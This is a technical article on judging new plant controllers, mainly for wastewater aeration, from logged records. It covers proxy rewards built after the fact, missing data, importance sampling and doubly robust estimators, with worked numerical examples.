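# Off-policy evaluation of plant controllers when the reward is built from plant records

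## Judging a new plant controller from old records

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses data produced by one controller to estimate how well another would perform. Engineers need it when they have a new rule for running a boiler, a chiller or a sewage works and want to estimate its performance before trying it on the equipment. They work from the plant log, the stored record of sensor readings and control actions. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) describes how modern chemical plants keep this record in a database called a historian, which collects operating data from the control system automatically.

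Old plant records usually don't include a score for how well the plant was running. Engineers construct one afterwards from the available readings, and it is only a proxy for what the plant's owners and regulators want. An offline evaluation of a new controller therefore depends on both this score and the estimation method, and either can be wrong even if the other is sound.

### Why not simply try it

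According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), safety and economics rule out testing partially trained controllers by switching them on in real production plants. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues regard deploying any untested controller in industry as risky and expensive (*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025).

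A simulator would be the next best way to test a controller, but many plants lack a good one. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) studies reactor start-ups and changes of product grade, where a mistake immediately produces material that can't be sold as intended. Accurate physical models of these operations take a lot of work to build, and the operators who know the unwritten procedures are retiring. The records of past runs are still available and cost nothing more to collect.

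### The terms, in one aeration tank

In a tank at a wastewater treatment plant, bacteria turn ammonium, a pollutant in sewage, into nitrate. They need oxygen to do this, which electric blowers supply by pushing air through the water. Every 15 minutes, a controller sets the blowers to high or low.

The *state* is the condition of the plant at the start of a step, which here means the ammonium and oxygen in the tank, the inflow and the water temperature. The *action* is the blower setting. A *controller* is a rule that chooses an action based on the state, for instance "high air when ammonium exceeds 4 mg/l, low air otherwise". Some controllers assign probabilities to the actions instead of fixing one. Researchers call a controller a "policy". They call the one that produced the log the "behaviour policy" and the one being assessed the "target policy". Plainer names for these are the *logged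 controller* and the *candidate controller*.

The *reward* is a number for each step, higher when the step went better. (Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) A controller's *value* is the total reward it would produce over a stated period, such as the 96 steps of a day, averaged over chance events. The total matters because actions affect later steps. For example, supplying less air at noon saves electricity then but leaves ammonium in the tank for the afternoon.

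Comparing the average reward over the low-air steps in the log with the average over the high-air steps is misleading. The logged controller used low air when the water was already fairly clean, so the low-air steps would look good even if low air did nothing useful. Inflow and temperature, which nobody at the plant sets, also affect the ammonium regardless of the blowers. OPE methods instead try to estimate the total reward the candidate would have collected if it had made all the decisions itself.

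How well the log can be used to judge the candidate depends on its *coverage*, the extent to which it contains the situations and actions that the candidate would produce. Suppose the candidate keeps the blowers on low until ammonium reaches 6 mg/l, but the logged controller always switched to high at 4. The log then has no example of low air between 4 and 6, the range where the two controllers differ. Plant data are prone to such gaps because most industrial controllers are deterministic, as Bloor and colleagues point out, so a given state always led to the same action. Human operators bring some variety, but Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) observe in *NeoRL*, a set of test problems for learning controllers from logs, that operators in production mostly take conservative actions in line with inherited practice.

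The candidate controller is often derived from the same log that is used to evaluate it. Durkin and colleagues describe the risk of fitting a value function to past data and then choosing the action with the highest predicted value. The predictions are least reliable for actions missing from the log, and choosing the highest one favors actions whose values are overestimated. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) gives the same warning about state–action pairs that the data represent poorly. A candidate derived this way tends to differ from the logged controller exactly where the log has little data.

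### Building a reward after the fact

Textbook treatments of OPE assume that each row of data already contains a reward. Qin and colleagues note that historical datasets in real scenarios contain no rewards, and that people calculate them from predefined, quantifiable goals, for example as a function of two successive states. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) uses a typical dataset, a water utility's log of tank levels, pump flows and speeds, pump power, water demand and electricity tariffs at 15-minute intervals from 2019 to 2023. The log doesn't record how well the network ran, so someone has to write a formula for that afterwards.

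A *proxy reward* is a computable score that stands in for the plant's real objective. It is a *retrospective reward* when engineers calculate it after the event from logged performance indicators.

**Choosing indicators.** Electricity use and ammonium in the outflow are the natural pair, but the choice is limited to quantities the plant recorded. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) trains a simulator on the public log of the Avedøre treatment plant, which covers two years and contains five measured process states (ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, oxygen and suspended solids) and six control variables.

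Plant readings arrive at different times, so they have to be aligned before a reward can be computed from them. At Avedøre the gap between samples varies from 1 to 20 minutes, and *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), on a drinking-water plant, found structure in the data at the scale of seconds, minutes, days and months. Someone has to choose a control step and average or thin the readings to fit it. The alignment also has to account for transport delay. If water takes six hours to travel from the tank to the outlet, an outlet reading at 16:00 mostly reflects the air supply at around 10:00, and a formula that joins columns by timestamp credits the wrong action.

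Forty-three percent of the Avedøre readings are missing. Industrial practitioners usually delete incomplete rows when preparing data for models of product quality, though Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) concede in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that this may not be theoretically rigorous. The other easy fix is to carry the last reading forward, but Simethy and colleagues avoid this because it makes the data falsely regular over long stretches.

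Both fixes can badly distort the results when the reason for a gap is related to the missing value. Suppose a plant is meant to sample ammonium on each of 100 nights. The level is 2 mg/l on 80 quiet nights and 10 mg/l on 20 bad nights, so the true average is 3.6 mg/l. On half of the bad nights, the crew is too busy with the upset to take the sample. The 90 recorded samples average 2.9 mg/l, and sampling for more nights under the same habits would not bring that average closer to 3.6.

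*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies evaluation when some rewards are missing, with examples from health care and marketing. Standard estimators assume complete reward records and can be biased without them. The paper's method learns how the next recorded state relates to the reward in rows where the reward exists, then applies that relation to rows where it is missing. This requires three demanding conditions: the next state must carry information about the reward; whether a reward goes missing may depend only on the current state, action and reward; and every reward level must have some chance of being recorded. An ammonium analyser that always drops out above a certain concentration violates the last condition. An earlier paper, *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), notes that an assumption about why data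 are missing is hard to justify and often requires subject knowledge, which in a plant may have to come from the night-shift operators.

Temperature and flow can be read immediately, but composition and viscosity have to be sampled and analyzed. Lawrence and colleagues say quality variables are usually measured once per eight-hour shift or once every 24 hours. If the controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, one daily measurement covers 96 decisions, and the simplest approach is to assign the same value to all of them.

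That can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose the blowers ran on high for half a day and on low for the other half, with a steady flow of water. Electricity costs €5 per step on high and €3 on low, and the engineers count each mg/l of ammonium in the outflow as €1 per step. The outflow contained 1 mg/l during high air and 5 mg/l during low air. The laboratory receives one mixed 24-hour sample and finds 3 mg/l.

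| Blower setting | Electricity | Actual ammonium | Score from actual ammonium | Ammonium after even spreading | Retrospective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | €5 | 1 mg/l | −6 | 3 mg/l | −8 |
| Low | €3 | 5 mg/l | −8 | 3 mg/l | −6 |

The day's total is −672 either way, so checking it against the daily books would not reveal the error. But a candidate controller that always chose low air would appear to earn −576 a day, 96 more than the logged controller. If the tank kept responding as before, the candidate would actually earn −768, which is 96 less.

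A better way to use the daily figure is to score whole days instead of individual steps. This avoids guessing at values for each step, but it reduces a year's scored records from 35,040 to 365. Another is to compare days on which the blowers ran low for different lengths of time. A day with a quarter of its steps on low would give a mixed sample of 2 mg/l, and a day with three quarters on low would give 4 mg/l. Together, these figures imply 5 mg/l for the low steps and 1 mg/l for the others. On a real plant, those days would also differ in rain and temperature, so the step values would be estimates from a model and would need to be checked as such.

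**Setting weights.** The indicators now need a common unit. Electricity has a tariff, but ammonium has no market price, and the €1 above was a choice. Durkin and colleagues give a full formula for their simulated polymer reactor. It adds a term for closeness to the target concentration and temperature to a term for progress since the previous step, then subtracts penalties for abrupt changes in the initiator feed and the coolant temperature, each with its own coefficient. The formula is a sensible description of a good start-up, but it includes only indirectly the paper's reasons for caring about start-ups, which are unsellable polymer and lost money.

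### How the reward departs from what the plant wants

The *real objective* is whatever the owners and regulators want from the plant, whether or not it is measured. A retrospective reward differs from this objective partly because of careless construction, but much of the difference would remain even if the reward were built carefully.

The plainest case is a reward that omits a harm. The European Union's recast wastewater directive aims, among other things, to reduce greenhouse gas emissions to sustainable levels, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Urban wastewater treatment. Recast* (2024). Treatment tanks can emit nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, in amounts that depend partly on the air supply. A reward based only on electricity and ammonium does not penalize a blower schedule that saves power but releases more of the gas. Avedøre's log includes a nitrous oxide signal,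 but a plant that never measured the gas cannot add the term in retrospect.

The measurements that count are also slow. Annex I of the directive, on EUR-Lex, bases its discharge tests on 24-hour samples. A plant serving a load equivalent to 150,000 people or more must take two a week. Measuring biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen the remaining pollution would consume, takes five days of incubation. Up to nine of the roughly 104 samples a year may fail, but under normal conditions none may exceed twice the oxygen-demand limit. Where the nitrogen limit applies to a plant of this size, it is an annual mean of 8 mg/l.

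A sum of 15-minute rewards does not capture this threshold. The tenth failing sample can put the plant out of compliance but barely changes the sum. The legal test also leaves out part of the real objective, because it disregards extreme values that result from unusual situations in heavy rain, even though that water still enters the river.

Some of the quantities used to compute the reward are estimates. A *soft sensor* is a mathematical model that infers a hard-to-measure quantity from easy measurements, which makes it an attractive way to fill in the reward between laboratory samples. Kubosawa and colleagues describe the principle for a distillation column that separates methanol from water: at constant pressure, a lower temperature at the top of the column means purer methanol. But if the log includes some hours at reduced pressure, when everything boils at a lower temperature, a soft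 sensor that uses only temperature will indicate purer methanol even though the purity has not changed. The reward calculated for those hours will be too high, and so will the estimated performance of a candidate controller that lowers the pressure.

Kubosawa and colleagues warn that soft sensors built statistically from records can perform very poorly in situations the records don't cover. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* (2023) notes that soft sensors are most valuable where information is scarce, which is also where a purely data-driven model would be expected to do badly. Lawrence and colleagues report that plants deal with this in daily use by retraining the model or shifting its output towards recent laboratory results. However, those corrections track the operating conditions of the logged controller, and a candidate controller may operate outside them.

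Hindsight can affect the reward through the choice of weights. With the actual ammonium figures in the table above, high air costs €5 plus the ammonium weight, and low air costs €3 plus five times the weight. High air is therefore cheaper when the weight is above €0.50 per mg/l, and low air is cheaper when it is below. A team might adjust the weight until last August scores highest, because everyone remembers it as a good month. Low air was enough that month because the water was warm and the bacteria worked quickly. The resulting low weight on ammonium partly reflects the weather, and in January it favours a blower setting that leaves the water dirty. This team has not been dishonest, but that would be harder to say of a team that chose the weight after seeing how its candidate controller scored under several weights.

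Measurement error does the most harm when it depends on the action. A probe that always reads 1 mg/l too low raises every controller's score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. But suppose the probe hangs in a corner of the tank where the water mixes properly only when the blowers run hard, and on low air it reads 2 mg/l below the true outflow. The low-air score then rises from −8 to −6 and ties with high air. With a slightly larger error, low air scores higher, and a candidate that uses more of it looks better only because of the probe's position. Averaging repeated readings does not remove this error.

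### Two errors that need separate answers

An offline score for a candidate can be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The estimate may differ from the candidate's proxy value, which is the total retrospective reward it would collect if it ran. This difference is the *estimation error*. The proxy value may also differ from the candidate's value by the real objective, and this difference is the *reward error*.

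Suppose an estimator returns −580 a day for the always-low candidate, which has a proxy value of −576 and a real value of −768. The estimation error is then 4 and the reward error is 192. Another year of log data might well reduce the estimation error, but it would not reduce the reward error, because the same formula would score the new rows. Testing the estimator on a held-back part of the log would not reveal the reward error either, since those rows carry the same reward.

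This candidate is also an example of *proxy gaming*, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the real objective. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a search for the controller with the highest retrospective reward would arrive at constant low air.

Estimates can also be unreliable when the reward is faultless. The log still has no coverage between 4 and 6 mg/l for the candidate that waits until 6, so any figure for it there is extrapolation. Ageing equipment also causes estimation error. Bloor and colleagues note that OPE assumes unchanging plant behaviour, so a log from before the blowers wore down doesn't describe the plant as it is now. They conclude in their survey, on the basis of estimation problems alone, that OPE needs further development before process engineers can rely on it.

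The estimators come in three families, all of which take the reward column as given. Importance sampling reweights the logged results by the importance weight, the candidate's probability of a logged action divided by the logged controller's probability of it. Model-based estimation fits a model to the log. The model is either a simulator in which the candidate can run or, in fitted Q evaluation (FQE), a function that predicts the future reward after each action if the candidate then takes over. A doubly robust estimate starts from a predicted value and corrects it with importance-weighted prediction errors. For one-step decisions, *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) shows that its doubly robust estimator converges to the candidate's value if either the model of the logged controller or the model of value is correctly specified.

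## Importance sampling and doubly robust estimates on a small treatment plant

We compare each estimate with the right answer on an invented aeration tank that is simple enough to solve by hand. Each hour, the load of ammonium entering the tank is low or high with equal probability, regardless of what happened before. The blower runs on low, at an energy cost of 1, or on high, at a cost of 3. Each recorded breach of the ammonia limit adds a penalty of 10, and the reward is the negative of the total cost. Breaches occur only when the load is high and the blower is on low, and the instruments record a breach in 10% of those hours. Other breaches may go unrecorded, but for now we treat the recorded reward as the true one.

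The logged controller sets the blower to low or high at random, choosing low with probability 0.5 at low load and 0.2 at high load. Candidate A always runs the blower on low. Candidate B runs it on low at low load and on high at high load. The table shows 1,000 logged hours in which every combination occurs exactly as often as expected, and the importance weight for each combination under each candidate.

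| Load | Blower | Hours in the log | Average reward | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 250 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | High | 250 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| High | Low | 100 (10 with a breach) | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| High | High | 400 | −3 | 0 | 1.25 |

The logged controller's own score is the plain average of the rewards, −2.4 an hour.

### Reweighting single hours

Importance sampling uses the hours in which the logged controller happened to do what the candidate would have done. At high load it chose low air one time in five, whereas A always would, so each of those hours gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and stands in for five. Hours in which A would have acted differently get a weight of zero. There are two ways to average the result:

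```
ordinary:   V = (1/n) · Σ Wᵢ·Gᵢ
weighted:   V = Σ Wᵢ·Gᵢ / Σ Wᵢ
```

Here n is the number of records, Wᵢ is the weight of record i and Gᵢ is its reward. For A, the 250 low-load hours contribute 250 × 2 × (−1) = −500. The 90 high-load hours without a breach contribute 90 × 5 × (−1) = −450, and the ten with a breach contribute 10 × 5 × (−11) = −550. Dividing the total of −1,500 by 1,000 gives −1.5. This is correct, because A would earn −1 at low load and an average of −2 at high load. The same calculation gives B its correct value of −2.0. On the recorded reward, both candidates beat the logged controller, and A beats B.

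The ordinary and weighted forms agree here because the weights add up to exactly 1,000, which is unlikely in a real log. If chance had produced 120 hours of low air at high load instead of 100, with 12 breaches, the ordinary form would still divide by 1,000 and its estimate would fall to −1.7. The weighted form would divide by 1,100 and give about −1.55. It is more stable but has some bias, which disappears as the log grows. With a single usable record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is just the reward that the logged controller obtained.

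With the ordinary form and the usual normal approximation, A's estimate has a 95% interval of about −1.85 to −1.15. Nearly all of the width comes from the ten breach hours. Each recorded breach lowers the estimate by 0.05, so a log with five breaches would have given −1.25. B never runs low air at high load, so breaches do not affect its estimate, and its interval is only −2.10 to −1.90.

The normal approximation is a little optimistic with so few breaches. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a stricter alternative, Hoeffding's inequality. It holds for any sample size and needs only the range of possible values. A's weighted rewards range from −55 to 0, so with 1,000 hours the inequality bounds the error at about 2.4 with 95% confidence, which is too wide to distinguish A from the logged controller. Jiang and Li say that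 such strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and that people use normal approximations instead.

### How much information the weighted log holds

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted log. The usual formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

```
effective sample size = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²
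```

For A this gives 1,000² ÷ 3,500, or about 286 hours, so six weeks of records contain roughly 12 days' worth of evidence about A. For B, whose choices are closer to the logged controller's, it gives about 615 hours.

Even that is too generous. The effective sample size is defined by comparing the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance from sampling the target directly. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show that the formula follows from this definition only through a series of approximations, one of which removes the quantity being averaged. The same weights can therefore work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. The software package *balance*, which corrects biased survey samples, uses a closely related measure, and its documentation (*balance*, 2023) states that the measure assumes the weights are uncorrelated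 with the outcome.

In the tank, the weights and rewards are correlated because every breach falls in an hour with a weight of 5. The weighted estimate from the log is only as precise as an estimate from running A for about 203 hours, so the formula's effective sample size of 286 is about 40% too high. An effective sample size as low as 3 would still be a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a value of 286 is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable.

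### Runs of several hours

Each hour can be evaluated separately here because the blower setting doesn't affect later hours. In a real tank it does affect them, so the estimate has to account for the sequence of actions that led to each state. Importance sampling does this by treating a whole run of T hours as one record. In the formulas above, G becomes the run's total reward and W becomes the product of its T hourly weights.

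The product of the weights quickly becomes unmanageable. A's squared weight averages 3.5 per step, so over ten steps the average is 3.5 to the tenth power, about 276,000. It grows this large because the logged controller rarely matches A for ten hours in a row. The logged controller runs low air in 35% of hours, but it does so for all ten hours in only about one ten-hour run out of 36,000. A plant would need about 41 years of records to expect one such run. The 1,000 hours contain 100 ten-hour runs, and most likely none of them matches A. The ordinary estimate would then be zero, which is the best possible score for a plant that only incurs costs, and the weighted estimate would be zero divided by zero.

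If one run did match, the formula would give an effective sample size of 1. Elvira and colleagues point out that it can never give a smaller value, even when the variance is infinite, and they regard this as a major defect.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the problem by giving each reward only the weights of the actions taken up to that point, since later actions can't have affected it:

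```
per-decision:   V = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ (ρᵢ,₁ · ρᵢ,₂ · … · ρᵢ,ₜ) · rᵢ,ₜ
```

Here ρᵢ,ₜ is the importance weight of the single action at step t of run i, and rᵢ,ₜ is the reward at that step. Published versions often include a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The mean squared weight is now only 3.5 for the first hour's reward and 12.25 for the second hour's, but it is still 276,000 for the tenth hour's. A weighted per-decision form divides each product of weights by its average across the log at that step. Jiang and Li say it is considered the most practical of these estimators. They also warn that variance easily grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when each reward has its own weight.

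Another approach replaces the product with the ratio of how often the candidate would be in a given state to how often the logged controller was in it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) lists several such methods. In the invented tank, neither controller affects the load, so this ratio is always 1, and A's weights stay at 2 and 5 however long the run. In a real tank, someone would have to estimate the ratio from the log. A controller that gives the bacteria too little air would spend much of its time at ammonium levels that the logged controller rarely reached, and the estimate would be least reliable at those levels.

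### When the logged controller never varies

Now suppose the logged controller always uses high air at high load but is otherwise unchanged. The 1,000 hours include 250 with low air at low load, 250 with high air at low load, and 500 with high air at high load. Low air at high load, the only combination that can cause a breach, never occurs.

Candidate A still runs low air all the time, and its true value is −1.5 an hour. Ordinary importance sampling gives 250 × 2 × (−1) ÷ 1,000 = −0.5. The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights, which is only 500, and gives −1.0. The ordinary form in effect assigns zero reward to the unseen half of A's hours. The weighted form leaves those hours out, which amounts to assuming that A performs as well in them as it does at low load. Both estimates are too favorable to A, and more data would not help, because the logged controller would never try the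 missing combination.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves the general rule for one-step decisions. The error in the ordinary estimate equals the part of the expected reward that comes from actions the logged controller never takes, with the sign reversed. A takes such actions in half the hours, at a reward of −2 each, so its estimate is too high by 1.0. In the paper's example, all rewards lie between −1 and 0. A method that picks the controller with the best estimate may then choose one worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, if the worse controller takes never-logged actions at least 60% of the time.

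The direction of the error depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the engineers had added 11 to every reward to make the figures positive, the missing hours would have counted as the worst possible result instead of the best. Ordinary importance sampling would then have given A a score of 5.0, or −6.0 after subtracting the 11, making A look terrible rather than excellent. Plant rewards are often costs with the sign reversed, so the error usually makes a controller look better than it is.

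The effective sample size does not reveal the gap in the log's coverage. It is 250 for A, only slightly below the 286 for the log that did cover A's actions. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5, the share of A's behavior that the log covers.

Much of the pessimism about OPE in the process-engineering survey by Bloor and colleagues comes from this problem. If the candidate proposes a different action from a deterministic logged controller, the importance weight is zero, so the estimate is uninformative wherever the two controllers disagree. Where they agree and are both deterministic, the weight is 1 and the log provides no new information. The survey's formula multiplies the weights over a whole episode, so a single disagreement gives the entire run zero weight. Bloor and colleagues add that weighted importance sampling and doubly robust estimators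 reduce variance but do not solve this problem.

The tank example supports the argument, though "uninformative" seems too mild. Suppose the logged controller is B, which always follows the load, and the engineers evaluate A over ten-hour runs. Only the one run in 1,024 with ten low-load hours in a row gets a positive weight. The ordinary estimate of A's cost for ten hours then averages about 0.01, but the true cost is 15. An engineer would probably notice so low a figure, whereas the −1.0 per hour in the earlier example is more dangerous because it looks reasonable.

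Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the logged controller has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, and note that this standard assumption typically rules out deterministic logged controllers. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators "fail drastically" because of bias when the logged actions were chosen without randomness.

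Human operators vary their decisions, but their logs don't record how probable each decision was. Durkin and colleagues treat their process data as coming from an unknown controller that could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control. The engineers therefore have to estimate the probabilities. If they estimate a 0.25 chance of low air at high load when it was really 0.2, A's weight there falls from 5 to 4 and A's ordinary estimate rises from −1.5 to −1.3.

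Operators may also act on information that the log lacks. Taufiq describes the standard assumption of "no unmeasured confounding", meaning that the choice of action depends only on the recorded situation and on chance. Suppose the operators run low air at high load only when the water is warm, and the log has no temperature column. Breaches occur in 10% of those hours. The water is cold in half of the high-load hours, when the breach rate with low air would be 30%. A would run low air in both warm and cold water, so it would have a breach in 20% of high-load hours and be worth −2.0. The estimate from the log would still be −1.5, with a healthy effective sample size and an average weight of 1.

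### Putting variation into the log

One reply to the survey is that plants don't have to accept the logs they have, and those logs may already contain some accidental variation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that a sequence of different logged controllers can be treated as one controller that varies. A plant that switched to high air at 4 mg/l of ammonium one year and at 5 mg/l the next has tried both air settings at ammonium levels between 4 and 5 mg/l. The comparison is fair only if the two years were otherwise alike. The paper also finds usable evidence near the boundary of a fixed rule, where almost identical situations led to different actions. The plant could compare hours just below 4 mg/l with hours just above it. This could help judge a small change in the threshold, but would reveal little about a controller like A.

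The other possibility is to add variation deliberately. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study how a company should choose its logging probabilities to make later estimates as accurate as possible. If the company knows nothing about the candidates or the rewards, choosing all actions equally often gives the best protection against the worst case. If it knows both, it should favor the actions that the candidate is likely to take and, among those, the ones with higher expected rewards. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 possible actions, 1,000 records from a well-designed log gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 from a uniform one.

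Their setting is a streaming service that recommends one item at a time and records whether the user plays it. A poor recommendation does little harm and doesn't affect the next user. At a treatment plant, a poor action may do considerable harm and may affect later conditions. Also, because a deterministic candidate such as A would take only one action in any given situation, the ideal log for evaluating it is one in which A runs the plant, which is what the engineers were trying to avoid.

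A plant would more likely choose a compromise, such as low air in a small, fixed share of high-load hours. For the tank, a 20% share gives a precision of ±0.35 for A after 1,000 hours, or six weeks, with about ten recorded breaches. A 5% share takes about 4,100 hours, or nearly six months, to reach the same precision, again with about ten breaches. The smaller share spreads the breaches over a longer period but does not avoid them, because the engineers need to count them. The survey's other objection, that equipment and operating conditions change over time, also applies, since a six-month log is likely to span more than one season.

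Deliberate randomization has two further advantages over relying on operators' habits. The plant can record the exact probability of each action at the time of the choice, so nobody has to estimate it later. The random draw also doesn't depend on water temperature or anything else missing from the log, which removes the hidden influence in the warm-water example. Both advantages disappear in any hour when an operator overrides the draw but the log keeps the original probability.

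Randomization may still be unacceptable. *Breaking Determinism* (2025), a paper on online advertising auctions, says randomization is often infeasible in live systems for business or performance reasons, and a plant must also consider safety and its discharge permit. Where randomization is possible, though, the variation seems to help a lot. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) created five datasets for press hardening, a way of forming metal parts, with the share of exploratory actions ranging from none to 80%. The study trained controllers on the data, which is a different task from evaluating them, and found that success depended heavily on how good and how exploratory the original controller was.

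I think the survey is right about most existing plant logs. Its argument does not apply to a log designed for off-policy evaluation, at least for the actions the operators were willing to try.

### Correcting a prediction

The doubly robust estimate starts with a model that predicts the reward for each load and blower setting. Averaging the predictions for the candidate's actions over all logged hours gives a first estimate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls this the direct method. It uses every hour in the log, including those in which the logged controller chose a different action from the candidate's, but any error in the model carries over directly into the estimate.

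That error can be estimated too. In each logged hour, the engineers know both the actual reward and the model's prediction for the action taken. The average difference between the two, weighted to match the candidate's actions, is an importance-sampling estimate of how far off the direct method is. Adding it to the first estimate gives the doubly robust formula:

```
V = (1/n) · Σ [ v(sᵢ) + ρᵢ · (rᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]
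```

Here q(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, v(s) is the predicted reward for what the candidate would do there, and ρᵢ is the importance weight.

In the original log, the logged controller used low air in 20% of high-load hours. If the model accounts for the price of electricity but not for breaches, it predicts −1 for low air and −3 for high air at any load. The direct method then gives A a value of −1.0. The model's predictions are correct except in the ten hours with a breach, when the actual reward is 10 lower than predicted. Each of these hours has a weight of 5, so the correction is 10 × 5 × (−10) ÷ 1,000 = −0.5. Adding it to the direct estimate gives −1.5, which is correct.

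The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the predicted reward or the probability of the logged controller's actions is correct. The table shows A's estimate in the four possible cases, where the wrong probability is again 0.25 instead of 0.2.

| Reward model | Correct probability | Wrong probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Ignores breaches | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Dudík and colleagues show that if both the model and the probability are wrong, the bias is the model's error times the relative error in the probability, averaged over the candidate's actions. In the tank, the model is off by 1 in half the hours and the probability is off by a fifth, so the bias is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is smaller than the bias of 0.5 from the model alone or 0.2 from importance sampling alone. However, the "actual" reward in the formula is the recorded one, so if the reward column is wrong,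 the correction pulls the estimate towards the incorrect records.

The guarantee also requires that neither the model nor the candidate depend on the records used for the correction, as Jiang and Li explain. If the engineers derived the candidate from the log, as they often do, they need to set aside part of the log to evaluate it. This may be difficult for plants with few breaches on record.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine public classification datasets. They hid all the answers except the one for a randomly chosen action, then estimated a classifier's error rate from the remaining answers. The direct method was badly biased. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate had the smaller overall error. The conditions were favorable because the researchers chose every action equally often and recorded the exact probabilities.

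In the tank, even a perfect reward model narrows A's interval only from ±0.35 to ±0.30, because it can predict that breaches occur in 10% of hours but not which hours. More generally, Jiang and Li note that their estimator reduces only the variance that comes from the logged controller's random choices, so it can still be imprecise with a perfect model if the rewards or the process are noisy. B has no breaches, and its interval shrinks from ±0.10 to ±0.06.

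For longer runs, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

```
V(t) = v(sₜ) + ρₜ · [ rₜ + V(t+1) − q(sₜ, aₜ) ]
```

Now q predicts all the remaining reward if the candidate takes over after action a, and V(t+1) is the estimate already calculated for the rest of the run. The predictions can come from fitted Q evaluation or a learned plant model. If q and v are zero everywhere, the formula becomes per-decision importance sampling. The weights still multiply from step to step, but they apply to prediction errors, which should be smaller than the rewards. Taufiq cautions that the variance remains high when the two controllers differ a lot.

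Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance further by dividing by the summed weights, as in weighted importance sampling, but this introduces a bias. With only one run in the log, their estimate reflects the value of the logged controller, and it moves towards the candidate's value as the number of runs increases. A small log can therefore make the candidate's value seem closer to the logged controller's than it is.

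None of this makes up for missing coverage. Suppose we use the log in which the logged controller always uses high air at high load, and the model that ignores breaches. The direct method estimates A's value as −1.0. The correction would have to come from hours of low air at high load, but the log has none, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at −1.0. If the model had predicted −6 for those hours, the doubly robust estimate would have been −3.5, and nothing in the log could have shown that to be wrong either. Knowing the logged controller's probabilities exactly, as the engineers do in this example, doesn't help. Only a correct reward model would, and the log has no data to check a model's predictions for those hours.

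Sachdeva and colleagues examine three ways to deal with such gaps. One is to forbid actions that the log doesn't contain. For A, this replaces low air at high load with high air, which turns A into B and gives it a reliable score of −2.0. Another is to fill in a reward for the missing actions. Assuming a breach in every unseen hour would give A −6.0, and assuming none would give it −1.0. The logged controller scores −2.5 in this log, so whether to approve A would depend entirely on the assumption. The third is to limit how often a candidate may choose actions outside the log. They found this particularly effective in their experiments, which used one-step decisions. A chooses such actions half the time and would fail any strict limit, although it is the best of the three controllers by the recorded reward.

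## How a sound estimate can approve a controller that games its reward

In the 1,000-hour log of the invented tank, candidate A, which always runs the blower on low, scored −1.5 an hour against −2.4 for the logged controller. The estimate looked sound because the log contained every action A would take, the importance weights averaged exactly 1, and the engineers knew the logged controller's probabilities. But they didn't know that the breach column was incomplete. Suppose the ammonium analyser takes one reading an hour and a typical breach lasts 12 minutes, so the analyser catches about one breach in five. At high load with low air, breaches happen in 50% of hours, but the log shows them in 10%. The log records only ten of the 50 breaches that happened in the 1,000 hours.

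The penalty for a breach is 10 whether or not the analyser detects it. The true average reward for low air at high load is therefore −6, not the recorded −2. The other combinations of load and blower setting never cause a breach, so their recorded rewards are correct.

| Controller | Recorded value per hour | Real value per hour | Recorded gain over the logged controller | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
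| Logged | −2.4 | −2.8 | – | – |
| A (always low) | −1.5 | −3.5 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| B (follows the load) | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

A has the best recorded score but is actually the worst of the three. The same flaw makes B look less useful than it is, because the log omits most of the breaches that the logged controller caused and B would have avoided.

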